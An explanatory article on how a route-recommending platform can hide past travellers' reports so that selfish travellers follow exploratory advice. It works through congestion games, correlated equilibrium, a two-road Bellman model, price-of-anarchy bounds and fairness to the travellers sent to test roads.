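# Can a route-recommending platform that hides information induce travellers to follow its advice?

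## Why might travellers ignore a route platform's advice?

A route-recommending platform, such as Google Maps or Waze, gathers reports about road conditions from its users and suggests a road to each new traveller. Travellers are free to ignore the suggestion, and they might do so because the road that would serve travellers as a whole is sometimes a poor one for the person advised to take it.

The platform has incomplete information about the roads, and much of it comes from users' trips. Waze, which has about 180 million monthly users, says on its help page that it collects data from every road that someone drives with the app open, and that it needs accurate data on all the neighbouring roads before it can pick the best one. If no user has driven a road lately, Waze lacks the recent data to compare it with the others until someone drives it.

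Kremer, Mansour and Perry (2014), in *Implementing the "Wisdom of the Crowd"*, report that Waze's president and co-founder admitted in an online recording that the app sometimes recommends a road because the company has no information on it. The driver's phone then sends back speed and position, and later drivers get better advice. They add that Waze has to be careful about how often it "sacrifices" drivers in this way, since drivers might stop using the app. The anecdote doesn't show how common the practice is. Li, Courcoubetis and Duan (2018), in *Recommending Paths*, describe Waze and Google Maps differently, as platforms that simply suggest whichever road currently has the lowest estimated travel cost. Both papers are theoretical, and neither establishes what the apps actually do.

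Some travellers ignore advice because they distrust it or prefer a road they know. Guo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions*, consider this problem for an emergency manager who recommends evacuation routes but cannot enforce them. Their model treats compliance as a probability that depends on factors including the difference in travel time, the familiarity of the route and the quality of recent advice. The manager estimates this probability by observing which routes people take. A diversion that turns out slower than the usual route can make people who leave later less likely to follow the advice.

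A traveller who has no habitual route and fully trusts the platform's competence may still ignore its advice because she suspects, correctly, that it is meant to benefit someone else.

### Congestion, selfish equilibrium and first best

The usual model of a clash between individual and collective route choice is the congestion game. Each player chooses among shared resources, such as roads, and how well a resource serves each player depends on how many choose it. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. Suppose 1,000 commuters drive from a suburb to a station. A wide, roundabout road takes 60 minutes however many people use it. The time on a short, narrow road is proportional to the number of people using it, so it takes 30 minutes if 500 use it and 60 minutes if all 1,000 do.

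The narrow road is never slower than the wide one, so everybody takes it and spends 60 minutes on the way. This is a selfish equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, because no driver can shorten her trip by switching roads while the others stay where they are. If an authority could assign the roads, it would send 500 drivers down each road. Those on the wide road would still need 60 minutes, those on the narrow road would need 30, and the average would fall to 45. This assignment is the first best, meaning it has the lowest total travel time a planner could achieve if travellers had to obey.

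The selfish outcome here costs 60/45, or 4/3, times as much as the first best. The price of anarchy is the largest value this ratio can take across all the cases a model allows. Because it measures the worst case, it can be high even when losses are small on most roads on most days.

### The cost of finding out

In Pigou's example, drivers know everything about the roads, and the loss arises because they slow each other down. Ignorance of the roads can cause a loss even without congestion. Li and colleagues isolate this effect in a model with one traveller at a time and two roads, a safe one with a known cost and a risky one that switches between good and bad conditions.

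A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The safe road takes 30 minutes. The risky road takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 50 if it is icy, and the chance of ice is 40 per cent, so the expected time is 32 minutes. Eleven travellers set out one after another, and the condition of the risky road stays the same all morning. If each cares only about her own trip, the first takes the safe road, and so does everyone after her, because nobody has found out whether the risky road is icy. The eleven trips take 330 minutes.

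If the platform sends the first traveller down the risky road, she expects to lose 2 minutes, and with bad luck she loses 20. The ten behind her learn the state of the road from her report, so they take the risky road if it is clear and the safe road if it is not, for an expected 24 minutes each. The expected total for all eleven is 272 minutes. Only the ten others benefit from the time she gives up to test the road.

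A platform explores when it sends someone down a road that looks worse now in order to learn about it for later travellers. A policy is a rule that turns the platform's information into a recommendation. The myopic policy always recommends the road that appears to have the lowest travel cost for the current trip. In the example, it never explores, and its travel cost is about 1.21 times the first best.

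A platform that serves an endless stream of travellers also has to weigh time saved in the distant future against time lost today. Discounting does this by multiplying each minute lost or saved by a factor β, between 0 and 1, once for every period of delay. With β = 0.9, a minute saved by the next traveller counts as 0.9 of a minute, and a minute saved by the traveller after her counts as 0.81. If the risky road in the example never changed, one exploratory trip would lose 2 minutes and save a discounted total of 6β + 6β² + 6β³ + … = 6β/(1 − β) minutes. The savings would exceed the loss whenever β was above one quarter, so even a platform that discounted the future fairly heavily would have reason to explore.

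A traveller choosing a route does not count the benefit to others of what they learn from her trip. Kremer and colleagues assume that each person acts once and leaves, so she has no stake in what anybody learns from her. A daily commuter has some stake, since she will be back tomorrow, but she would rather that another driver tried the uncertain route. Economists who study groups of repeated experimenters typically find too little experimentation for this reason. In discussing navigation apps, *Bayesian Exploration* (2016) treats drivers as both consumers and producers of information, and holds that self-interested people will not explore merely because someone asks them to.

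### Obedience and correlated equilibrium

A recommendation satisfies obedience, which many papers call incentive compatibility, if no traveller who receives it expects to gain by taking another road, assuming that the others follow theirs. Chakarov, Cohen and Srebro (2026), in *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information*, write the condition in terms of rewards. In terms of travel costs, it requires that for every road r that the platform may recommend, and every alternative road a,

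E[cost of r | advice is r] ≤ E[cost of a | advice is r],

where E stands for the expected value. The expectation also takes account of what the traveller knows apart from the advice: the policy, her place in line (her position in the sequence of people the platform has served) and the assumption that everyone before her complied. That last assumption matters because earlier trips produced the data behind the current advice. If earlier travellers had gone their own way, the same recommendation would rest on different reports and would mean something else. The inequality also allows ties, and Chakarov and colleagues note that the classic results count on travellers to comply when the two roads look equally good.

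The idea comes from the correlated equilibrium, which the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator randomly draws a combination of actions, using odds that all the players know, and privately tells each player her own action. The odds and advice form a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by departing from her advice while the others follow theirs. Forges and Ray (2024) go through one of Aumann's examples in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*. Two players choose at the same time, one a row and the other a column. Each cell shows the row player's payoff and then the column player's, and higher is better.

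| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 6, 6 | 0, 0 | 2, 7 |
| **Middle** | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 3, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

The mediator picks Top–Left, Top–Right or Bottom–Left, each with probability one third. If the row player hears "Bottom", she knows the column player heard "Left", so Bottom is her best reply, with a payoff of 7. If she hears "Top", she knows only that the column player is equally likely to have heard "Left" or "Right". Top then earns her 4 on average, Bottom 3.5 and Middle 1.5, so she follows the advice. The game is symmetric, so the same reasoning applies to the column player. Each player's expected payoff is 5, compared with about 4.67 in the best equilibrium they could reach without the mediator.

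The row player follows the advice "Top" only because she doesn't know what the column player was told. If she learned that the column player heard "Left", she would switch to Bottom and get 7 instead of 6. If she learned that the column player heard "Right", she would switch to Middle and get 3 instead of 2.

Li and colleagues apply the concept to roads. The platform is the mediator, the road it recommends is the private signal, and it may withhold the reports of past travellers.

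### Commitment and the sophisticated traveller

For a recommendation to mean anything, the traveller must know something about how the platform arrives at it. In the theory, the platform therefore commits to a policy before the road conditions and reports come in, and then sticks to it. Travellers know the policy but not the data that go into it. *Information Design* (Bergemann and Morris, 2019) surveys how one party can steer others through information alone, which economists call Bayesian persuasion when there is a single receiver. It places the commitment at the start of the sequence of events. It also shows that the platform loses nothing by sending only recommendations, because any richer message would lead the traveller to some action, which the platform could name instead.

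The assumption that a platform can commit to its rule is a strong one. A platform that could depart from its rule would be tempted to explore a little more than it had promised, and travellers who expected this would trust its advice less. Bergemann and Morris accept that the assumption may be problematic in many settings but defend it as a benchmark. Companies also often keep their rules secret. Kremer and colleagues mention the travel site TripAdvisor, whose ranking formula is proprietary.

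Li and colleagues nevertheless assume a "sophisticated" user who knows how the roads behave statistically and how the platform's algorithm works, and who has unlimited ability to reason from that knowledge. She works out from each recommendation what the platform must have seen. She is the hard case because a scheme that persuades her cannot depend on people misunderstanding the algorithm or failing to think it through. The inference may be even easier where drivers also create the congestion because, as *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games* (2025) explains, the state of the traffic then depends on where people drove. Even if she follows the advice, other travellers might not. A driver who wrongly believed that the app experimented on her on every second trip might reject good advice.

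The icy road example shows how sophisticated travellers can defeat a platform that hides its reports. Suppose the platform recommends the risky road to the first traveller, who knows she is first. There are no reports yet, so the advice gives her no information about the ice. She still expects 32 minutes on the risky road and takes the safe one. The second traveller can work this out, so she knows that nobody has tested the risky road and that her advice is equally uninformative. The same reasoning applies to each traveller up to the eleventh. Kremer and colleagues prove more generally that no recommendation policy can get anyone to explore when travellers know their place in line and even the worst outcome of the favoured option beats the average of the untried one. Mansour, Slivkins and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration*, likewise call the problem "hopeless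 for some priors", meaning for some starting beliefs.

The platform could publish every report, but selfish travellers would then see when a recommended road looked worse and would explore too little. It could give no information, not even a recommendation, but then everyone would take the road that looked better at the outset. It could pay people to explore, but Li and colleagues set this option aside because many traffic apps have no practical way to do it. The remaining option is to recommend a road and hide the other information. The question is whether the platform can choose what to hide so that even a sophisticated, selfish traveller finds it in her own interest, without payment, to go where the first best would send her.

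## What goes wrong when travellers can see everything the platform knows?

Selfish travellers who can see every report explore too little. The resulting loss depends on how quickly the risky road's condition changes, how reliable the reports are and how much weight the platform gives to later trips. The two-road model that Li and colleagues presented at the networking conference INFOCOM in 2019 is small enough that this loss can be calculated.

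### Two roads and a hidden condition

In each period, one traveller chooses between a safe road and a risky one. The safe road always costs c_M. The risky road has an expected cost of c_H when its condition is bad and c_L when it is good, where c_L < c_M < c_H. After each period, the condition stays the same with probability q and otherwise switches. Conditions tend to last, so q is above one half.

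This model has no congestion, so each traveller affects the others only through what the platform learns from her trip. Later models, such as the one in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, include congestion.

Nobody observes the condition of the risky road directly, but travellers who take it meet hazards more often when the condition is bad. The platform records a 1 if a traveller on this road meets a hazard and a 0 if she doesn't. If she takes the safe road, the platform gets no information about the risky one. A single report isn't enough to establish the risky road's condition, because a traveller can meet a hazard even when the condition is good and can have a clear trip when it is bad.

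Suppose a hazard costs 1 and a clear trip costs 0. The chance of a hazard is 0.9 in the bad condition and 0.1 in the good one, so c_H = 0.9 and c_L = 0.1. The condition persists with probability q = 0.9, the safe road costs c_M = 0.7, and the discount factor is β = 0.9.

### From a report to a belief

The belief x is the probability, given past reports, that the risky road is now in its bad condition. The platform updates it in two steps. It first uses Bayes' rule to take account of the report. If p_H and p_L are the chances of a hazard in the bad and good conditions, the revised belief is

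x₁ = p_H x / [p_H x + p_L(1 − x)] after a hazard report, and

x₀ = (1 − p_H)x / [(1 − p_H)x + (1 − p_L)(1 − x)] after a clear report.

If nobody drove the risky road, the belief stays at x. The second step allows for a change of condition before the next traveller sets out. A revised belief z becomes

T(z) = qz + (1 − q)(1 − z).

The first term is the chance that the road was bad and stayed bad, and the second is the chance that it was good and turned bad.

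Suppose the belief is 0.5 and a traveller reports a hazard. Bayes' rule gives 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The transition step then gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The next traveller's expected cost on the risky road is 0.9 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.756. After a clear report, the revised belief is 0.1, the next belief is 0.18 and the expected cost is 0.244. One report therefore moves the expected cost from 0.5 to either slightly above the safe road's 0.7 or well below it.

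Old reports lose their value as time passes. If nobody drives the risky road after the hazard report, the belief falls from 0.82 to 0.756, then to 0.705 and 0.664, and approaches 0.5. Each period without a report removes a fifth of its distance from 0.5, because T(z) − 0.5 = (2q − 1)(z − 0.5) and 2q − 1 is 0.8 here. (With these particular numbers, the risky road's expected cost is 0.1 + 0.8x, which is also the next belief if nobody drives it. This is why 0.756 appears in both roles.)

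### The platform's problem

If travellers had to obey, the platform would choose each road to minimise the discounted cost of all trips. Let V(x) be the lowest total it can achieve from belief x onwards, and let c(x) = c_L + (c_H − c_L)x be the risky road's expected cost for the current trip. The chance of a hazard report is P₁ = p_H x + p_L(1 − x), and the chance of a clear one is P₀ = 1 − P₁. V then satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the total into the cost of the current trip and the discounted cost of everything after it:

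V(x) = min { c_M + βV(T(x)), c(x) + β[P₁V(T(x₁)) + P₀V(T(x₀))] }.

The platform can send the traveller down the safe road, which adds c_M to the total and leaves the platform with a belief updated only for the passage of time. Or it can send her down the risky road, which adds c(x) on average and leaves the platform with one of two better-informed beliefs. It chooses the option with the lower total.

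The equation puts a price on information. Rearranged, it tells the platform to use the risky road whenever

c(x) − c_M ≤ β{V(T(x)) − [P₁V(T(x₁)) + P₀V(T(x₀))]}.

The left side is the current traveller's expected loss from taking the risky road. The right side is the value of her report, meaning how much it lowers the expected cost of later trips. This value is never negative, since the platform could always ignore the report. It is positive when the report might lead the platform to send a later traveller down a different road.

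### Where selfish travellers stop

The myopic policy leaves out the right side. It uses the risky road only if c(x) is no higher than c_M, which means only if

x ≤ (c_M − c_L)/(c_H − c_L).

In the example, this cut-off is (0.7 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75. At a belief of 0.75, the two roads have the same expected cost for the current traveller, but only the risky one produces a report. If the report has any value, the platform therefore prefers the risky road at 0.75 and at beliefs a little above it. Solving the Bellman equation numerically for these values gives an optimal cut-off of about 0.80.

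The difference shows up soon after a hazard report. The table follows the first four travellers when the first of them meets a hazard.

| Traveller | Belief before the trip | Expected cost of the risky road | Myopic choice | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | Risky | Risky |
| Second | 0.82 | 0.756 | Safe | Safe |
| Third | 0.756 | 0.705 | Safe | Risky |
| Fourth | 0.705 if nobody has tested the road since | 0.664 | Risky | Depends on the third traveller's report |

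The third traveller expects to lose only about 0.005 by taking the risky road. If she doesn't take it, the fourth traveller will, at an expected cost of 0.664. If she does, the fourth can use her report to choose a road. With probability 0.295 the third traveller's trip is clear, and the fourth then takes the risky road at an expected cost of 0.344. Otherwise the fourth takes the safe road at a cost of 0.7. The report therefore lowers the fourth traveller's expected cost to 0.595, a saving of 0.069, which is about fourteen times what the third traveller expects to lose.

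The optimal policy does not test the road at every opportunity. Sending the second traveller down it would leave her 0.056 worse off and the third about 0.067 better off after discounting, so the test would produce a net gain. But waiting one period is better, because by then the risk has fallen enough that the traveller who tests the road is almost no worse off.

### Does the optimal policy have a single cut-off?

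It seems natural for the platform to use the risky road up to some belief and the safe road beyond it. This is hard to prove because, as the risky road looks worse, the loss from testing it rises steadily, but the value of the report might rise too. Testing could then, in principle, be worthwhile over a second range of beliefs.

Li and colleagues prove that there is a single cut-off when β(2q − 1) is below 2/3, and conjecture that the same is true otherwise. The condition holds when beliefs fade quickly or the platform discounts the future heavily. In the example, β(2q − 1) = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is slightly above 2/3, so the proof does not cover it, but the numerical solution still has a single cut-off.

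Results for similar problems suggest that the gap comes from the proof techniques. *On the Whittle Index for Restless Multi-armed Hidden Markov Bandits* (2016) examines a choice between a fixed reward and an option with two hidden states and a noisy binary signal. It shows that the optimal rule has approximately threshold form in general, and exactly that form in special cases. In *Restless bandits with imperfect binary feedback* (2026), Niño-Mora studies radio channels that are free or busy, where a successful transmission proves that the channel was free but a failure is ambiguous. He verifies that the conditions guaranteeing a threshold rule hold for some positions of the threshold. His numerical tests of the remaining positions, over a wide range of parameters, found no violation.

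Li and colleagues compare their difficulty with Sheldon Ross's conjecture that someone searching for a target that moves between two sites should switch sites at a single threshold of belief about where the target is. *A proof of Ross's conjecture for two-site moving-target search* (Li, 2026) has since settled that problem for all parameter values. The proof does not carry over directly to the roads, because only one of the two roads produces reports and the trips never end, whereas in Ross's problem searching either site gives information and finding the target ends the process.

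The argument that the platform should explore beyond 0.75 requires only that a report involves no extra loss at the myopic cut-off and has some value to later travellers, so it does not depend on the conjecture.

### Why open data reproduces the myopic policy

Suppose the platform publishes every report, along with its recommendation. A sophisticated traveller knows q and the chances of a hazard, so she can calculate the same belief as the platform. She then compares c(x) with c_M and takes the road with the lower cost. The recommendation can't change her mind, because the platform worked it out from reports she has already seen. When the platform recommends the risky road to the third traveller in the table, she sees that its cost is 0.705 on average and takes the safe road, whose cost is 0.7. Publishing only the current belief would have the same effect.

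This is a case of a wider problem with learning from other people's experience. Computer scientists call a choice among options with unknown rewards a bandit problem, and a rule that always takes the option with the best record so far a greedy algorithm. *Bandit Social Learning* (2023) points out that a greedy algorithm can also represent a sequence of new, short-sighted people who each see the full history. Suppose two options each give a reward of 0 or 1, and each has been tried once. If the better option gave 0 and the worse one gave 1, the worse option's average will always stay above 0, so nobody will try the better one again. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reviews work showing that such failures have a positive probability in typical bandit problems and remain likely even when the history begins with many trials of each option.

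Open data does less damage in some cases because the condition of the risky road changes. With c_M = 0.7, travellers who avoid the road after a hazard return once the belief falls below 0.75, which it eventually does because it drifts towards 0.5. If the belief starts at 0.5, the long-run cost under the myopic policy is only about 1 per cent higher than under the first best.

If the safe road has a lower cost, travellers may never return to the risky one. When c_M is 0.4, the cut-off is 0.375. Suppose a clear report has brought the belief down to 0.18, so the next traveller takes the risky road, and she meets a hazard. The belief jumps to 0.63, then falls towards 0.5 but never below it. Because it stays above the cut-off, every later traveller takes the safe road. The risky road will be in good condition about half of the time, but nobody will be there to report it.

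### How bad can open data be?

Li and colleagues show that the price of anarchy under the myopic policy is 1/(1 − β). At β = 0.9, the total cost can therefore get arbitrarily close to ten times the first-best cost but can't exceed that.

The upper limit follows from comparing the two policies. While the risky road has the lower expected cost, both policies use it, since it also yields a report. Their costs are therefore the same until the belief first passes the myopic cut-off. At that point both roads cost the next traveller at least c_M on average, so the first best costs at least c_M in total from then on. Under the myopic policy, each traveller's expected cost is at most c_M, because she can always take the safe road, so the total from then on is at most c_M(1 + β + β² + …) = c_M/(1 − β).

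Coming close to this limit requires one trip to reveal a road that is almost free for everybody afterwards. Suppose the risky road costs 1 in its bad condition and nothing in its good one, and its condition never changes. A hazard occurs exactly when the road is bad, so the first report reveals its condition. The road is bad with probability 0.01, so its expected cost is 0.01. The safe road costs very slightly less.

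A selfish traveller takes the safe road to save that tiny difference. So does everyone after her, and the total discounted cost is about 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. If the platform can order the first traveller to test the risky road, it incurs a cost of 0.01 for the test. With probability 0.99 the road is good and all later trips have zero cost. With probability 0.01 it is bad and the later travellers take the safe road, at a discounted cost of 0.09. The expected total is 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.0109, so the myopic policy costs about 9.2 times as much.

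In general, if x is the chance that the road is bad and the safe road costs almost exactly x, the ratio is 1/(1 − β + βx), which approaches 1/(1 − β) as x shrinks. The worst case combines a very small chance of a very large loss with an almost certain benefit that lasts for ever. Few real roads are like this, and the 1 per cent loss in the earlier example shows that an ordinary case can be far from the limit. The limit also rises with β, because a test is worth more when the platform gives more weight to later travellers.

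### What if nobody uses the reports?

If the platform withheld everything, including its recommendation, travellers would have to rely on the long-run odds. The condition is bad half the time, so every traveller would compare c_M with (c_H + c_L)/2 and make the same choice every time. Li and colleagues find that the price of anarchy is then unbounded.

For example, suppose a risky road costs 1 when bad and nothing when good, and a safe road costs 0.4. Travellers without any information expect a cost of 0.5 on the risky road, so they all take the safe one. With β = 0.9, their discounted total cost is 4. Suppose the platform knows from earlier reports that the risky road is currently good, and the road's condition persists with probability q = 0.9999. Sending everyone down it would have a discounted total cost of about 0.009, less than one four-hundredth as much. As q approaches 1, that total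 approaches zero while the uninformed travellers' total stays at 4, so the ratio of their total to the platform's has no upper limit.

Sharing the data openly would have worked well here, because travellers who saw the good news would have willingly taken the risky road. A platform that hides its reports to encourage exploration must therefore still convey some of the information in them through its recommendation.

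## Why does hiding past reports make the advice worth following?

A traveller who sees only a recommendation can't tell whether the platform is sending her down the risky road because it looks good or because it needs testing. She has to judge the advice by how it turns out on average, and Li and colleagues prove that the first-best advice is good enough to follow by that standard.

### The information restriction mechanism

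Under Li and colleagues' information restriction mechanism, the platform updates its belief x each period from all the reports so far, finds the road that the optimal policy prescribes at that belief, and tells the traveller only which road to take. She doesn't see the reports, the belief or the advice given to others, but she knows the platform's rule, the roads' costs and the chance q that a condition persists. She assumes that her trip falls at a random time in a system that has been running for a long time.

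Li and colleagues prove in Theorem 9 that each traveller does best to take the recommended road if she expects the others to do so. If they all do, the total cost equals the first best, so the price of anarchy is 1, compared with 1/(1 − β) under open data.

The proof treats the two possible recommendations separately.

### When the advice is "safe"

The optimal policy recommends the safe road only when the current traveller's expected loss on the risky road, c(x) − c_M, exceeds the value of her report. That value is never negative, so c(x) is above c_M at every belief where the policy recommends the safe road.

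A traveller who hears "safe" doesn't know x, but she can infer that it is above the myopic cut-off. The risky road would then be worse for her on average, so she takes the safe one. She would make the same choice if she could see the reports. This step doesn't depend on the conjecture that the optimal policy has a single cut-off.

### When the advice is "risky"

The platform recommends the risky road at some beliefs where it is the cheaper road for the current trip and at others where it is the dearer one. A traveller who hears "risky" has to average over all of them. Let p be the long-run share of travellers who hear "risky", and let r be the average cost of the risky road on those occasions. The average cost per trip is then

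g = p r + (1 − p) c_M.

The platform could send everyone down the safe road forever, at a discounted total cost of c_M/(1 − β). V(x) is the lowest discounted total cost it can achieve from belief x, so it is at most c_M/(1 − β) at every belief.

This limit applies to discounted totals, while a traveller who arrives at a random moment cares about the average trip. The Bellman equation connects them. Under the optimal policy, V before a trip equals the expected cost of that trip plus β times the expected value of V before the next one. Over a long run of trips, the average of V is the same whether one starts counting at the first trip or the second. If V̄ is this average, then

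V̄ = g + βV̄, so g = (1 − β)V̄ ≤ c_M.

Substituting the formula for g gives p r + (1 − p) c_M ≤ c_M, which simplifies to p(r − c_M) ≤ 0. So if the platform ever recommends the risky road, r is at most c_M, and a traveller who hears "risky" has no reason to refuse. If r were higher than c_M, the platform would do better on average by giving up the risky road.

### How the averaging works in an example

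Suppose the risky road costs 1 when bad and 0 when good, so one trip reveals its condition. The safe road costs 0.4, and q and β are both 0.9. The next traveller believes the risky road is bad with probability 0.1 if the last trip found it good, and 0.9 if the last trip found it bad. The 0.9 then falls towards 0.5 for as long as nobody takes the road.

With open data, no one would take the risky road after the first bad trip, as in the earlier example with a safe road at 0.4. The optimal policy, found by solving the Bellman equation, sends the six travellers after a bad trip down the safe road and the seventh down the risky one, at a belief of 0.605. If the seventh traveller's trip is clear, the platform keeps recommending the risky road until someone has a bad trip, then sends the next six down the safe road again.

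From one bad trip to the next, travellers take an average of six trips on the safe road and 4.95 on the risky one. The table shows what this means for a traveller who arrives at a random moment.

| Advice | Share of travellers | Average cost of the risky road | Cost of the safe road |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Risky", after a clear trip | 36% | 0.100 | 0.4 |
| "Risky", as a test | 9% | 0.605 | 0.4 |
| "Risky", both cases together | 45% | 0.202 | 0.4 |
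| "Safe" | 55% | 0.746 | 0.4 |

A traveller who knew she was the tester would refuse the advice. But she knows only that about one in five people who hear "risky" are testers. She expects a cost of 0.202 if she complies and 0.4 if she doesn't. The average cost of all trips is 0.310, about 22 per cent less than the 0.4 that everyone eventually faces with open data.

### A test for any policy

The proof suggests a more general test, which is an original calculation based on Li and colleagues' model. It applies when there are two roads and travellers who set out in the same period don't slow one another down. Under hiding, travellers obey a policy exactly when its long-run average cost is no higher than that of always taking the safe road and no higher than that of always taking the risky one:

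g ≤ min(c_M, (c_H + c_L)/2).

The second benchmark is fixed because the risky road is bad half the time whatever the platform recommends. *When Congestion Games Meet Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes the traffic information in Li and colleagues' work as exogenous, meaning that it does not depend on which routes users choose. The test needs this assumption because a road that deteriorated with use would have no fixed average.

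Write m for (c_H + c_L)/2, and let s be the average cost of the risky road on the occasions when the advice is "safe". Averaging over all occasions gives m = p r + (1 − p) s. Subtracting each benchmark from g = p r + (1 − p) c_M then gives

g − c_M = p(r − c_M), and

g − m = (1 − p)(c_M − s).

If travellers follow the advice, r is at most c_M, because otherwise those told "risky" would refuse, and s is at least c_M, because otherwise those told "safe" would refuse. Both right-hand sides are therefore zero or negative, so g is no higher than either benchmark.

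Suppose that g is no higher than either benchmark. Then both left-hand sides are zero or negative. If the platform sometimes recommends each road, p and 1 − p are positive, so r is at most c_M and s is at least c_M, and travellers obey. If it only ever recommends one road, only the condition for that road matters.

A traveller who follows the advice "safe" but ignores "risky" always takes the safe road, and one who does the reverse always takes the risky road. Disobeying one recommendation is therefore the same as sticking to one road, and the two benchmarks are the travel costs of doing so. With three roads, a traveller could disobey one recommendation and still follow the other two, so the two would no longer be equivalent.

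Related results appear in work on learning algorithms. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2024) uses similar algebra to show that, when there are two options, a designer need only check that people will follow advice to take the one that looks worse at first. If they do, they will also follow advice to take the other. *Prior-Agnostic Incentive-Compatible Exploration* (Ramalingam, Bastani and Roth, 2026) notes that two standard measures of an algorithm's regret are equal when there are two actions. One compares the algorithm with a single fixed action, and the other with a rule that replaces each recommended action with another.

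The first best passes the test because the platform could have used either road throughout. Worse policies can pass too. In the example, a platform that waited for only one traveller after each bad trip, instead of six, would retry the risky road far too often. Its average cost would be 0.368, which is still below 0.4, so travellers would obey. If it didn't wait at all, it would recommend the risky road every time, the average cost would be 0.5, and travellers would refuse. This room for error matters for platforms that have to learn their policy from data.

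A platform can also fail by being too cautious. Suppose the safe road costs 0.6 and the risky road costs 0.5 on average, so the risky road is better for a traveller with no information. If the platform waited for 20 travellers after every bad trip, its average cost would be 0.501. A traveller told to take the safe road would expect the risky one to cost 0.599, slightly less than the safe one, and would ignore the advice.

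### What travellers must know and believe

Travellers must know the platform's rule and be sure that the platform will keep to it, which *Incentivized Exploration via Filtered Posterior Sampling* (2024) also assumes. To apply the two-benchmark test, a traveller needs only three average costs: for a trip by people who follow the advice, for the safe road and for the risky road. She has to trust these figures, but she doesn't need to know β, reconstruct the platform's beliefs or have the unlimited reasoning of Li and colleagues' sophisticated user.

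She must also care only about the expected cost. In the example, a traveller who hears "risky" has about a one in five chance of a trip that costs 1, while the safe road always costs 0.4. Someone with a flight to catch might reasonably prefer the safe road. Slivkins lists risk aversion among the issues that the standard theory leaves out, along with dislike of being singled out for exploration and reluctance to follow advice that comes without evidence. A platform could respond to this reluctance by showing some of its data. Immorlica, Mao and colleagues (2018) design systems that do this in *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure*. Each person sees the choices and results of a preselected set of earlier users, and the designs rely on weaker assumptions about how people reason.

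The assumption that travellers arrive at a random moment makes a large difference. In the earlier example of the icy road, hiding failed because the first of the eleven travellers knew she was first. Suppose instead that each traveller thinks she is equally likely to be in any place in line. If everyone complies, the average trip takes 272/11, or about 24.7 minutes. This is less than both the 30 minutes of the safe road and the 32 minutes expected on the risky one, so all eleven travellers follow the advice. Kremer and colleagues made the same general point about travellers who know nothing about their place in line.

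This argument still holds if a traveller knows the time, provided that the time doesn't help her work out when the next test is due. Ramalingam and colleagues make a similar distinction in their model, where people may know the time but must be uncertain how many others the system has served before them. But travellers who know that a platform has only just opened can reason much as the first traveller on the icy road did.

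The mechanism works only if travellers have no other source of data, and even a small leak can make it fail. If a traveller in the example heard "risky" and learned that the person before her had heard "safe", she would know she was the tester and would take the safe road. Chakarov and colleagues mention a driver who hears a traffic report on the radio and ignores an exploratory suggestion.

Finally, travellers must report truthfully. In the two-road model, a traveller gains nothing from either a true or a false report, because her trip is over and she won't be back, so Li and colleagues have to assume that she tells the truth. An app that records speed and position automatically relies less on her honesty. A commuter who expected to use the road again might lie to keep others away from it, but only if other travellers slowed her down.

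### Compliance is not the only equilibrium

Theorem 9 shows that no traveller gains by being the only one to disobey. This doesn't guarantee that travellers will end up obeying, because if most of them disobey, each may also gain nothing by starting to obey.

Suppose everybody in the example ignores the advice and takes the safe road. No reports arrive from the risky road, and the platform's belief drifts to 0.5. The optimal policy calls for a test at that belief, so the platform recommends the risky road to everyone. A traveller who expects the others to refuse knows that nobody has tested the road recently. She expects it to cost 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the safe road, so she refuses as well. Every trip costs 0.4, and the platform never gathers the data that would make its advice useful.

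Game theorists call an outcome "babbling" when its messages carry no information. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (Geffner, 2026) examines advisers who know the true state but may send the same messages whatever it is, in which case the receiver chooses the action that looks best without advice. The platform's problem has a different cause, since it follows its rule but has no recent reports to put into it.

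This breakdown depends on which road travellers prefer when they have no information. If the safe road cost 0.6, travellers who ignored the advice would all take the risky road and keep producing reports. After a bad trip, the platform would recommend the safe road, and a traveller would want to follow that advice, knowing it was based on recent data.

*Robust Information Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Complementarities* (2026) sets a stricter standard than ordinary obedience. Agents receive invitations in some order, and each must be willing to comply even if she expects only those invited before her to do so. The first agent must therefore be willing to comply even if she expects no one else to. When the safe road costs 0.4, no traveller would test the risky road under this standard.

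### Who gains and who loses

Before she opens the app, every traveller in the example has an expected cost of 0.310 with the mechanism, instead of 0.4 without it. Once the platform has chosen the advice, the benefit is uneven. Travellers who hear "safe" have a cost of 0.4, as they would have anyway. Those sent down the risky road after a clear trip there expect to save 0.3 each, while the tester expects to lose about 0.2. Between one bad trip and the next, the savings add up to about 1.19, which is more than the tester's expected loss.

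The platform knows about the tester's loss when she sets out, but she doesn't. This isn't deception in the model, because the platform has announced its rule and follows it. Travellers know that some recommendations are tests and how common these are. A recommendation of "risky" therefore means that someone who knows only the advice should expect to do at least as well on the risky road as on the other, not that the risky road is faster today. A real app that used the same policy but labelled every suggestion "fastest route" would mislead its testers.

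A traveller could accept that the platform had been honest and still object that it knowingly gave her the worse road. Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, argue that users may see such recommendations as "a betrayal of trust". They consider a strict duty to choose as each user would with all of the system's information, but this leads to the myopic policy, which rarely learns anything. As a compromise, they propose that a recommendation should never leave a user worse off, in expectation, than the option she would have chosen without the system. The system must judge this using its own information rather than hers. It may recommend a poor option as part of a lottery if better options in the same lottery make up for it.

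In the two-road model, the effect of this guarantee depends on which road a traveller would take without the app. When the safe road costs 0.4, she would take it. Sending her to test the other road, at an expected cost of 0.605, would break the guarantee. Choosing testers by lottery wouldn't help, because any chance of being chosen raises her expected cost above 0.4, so the platform would have to give up exploration.

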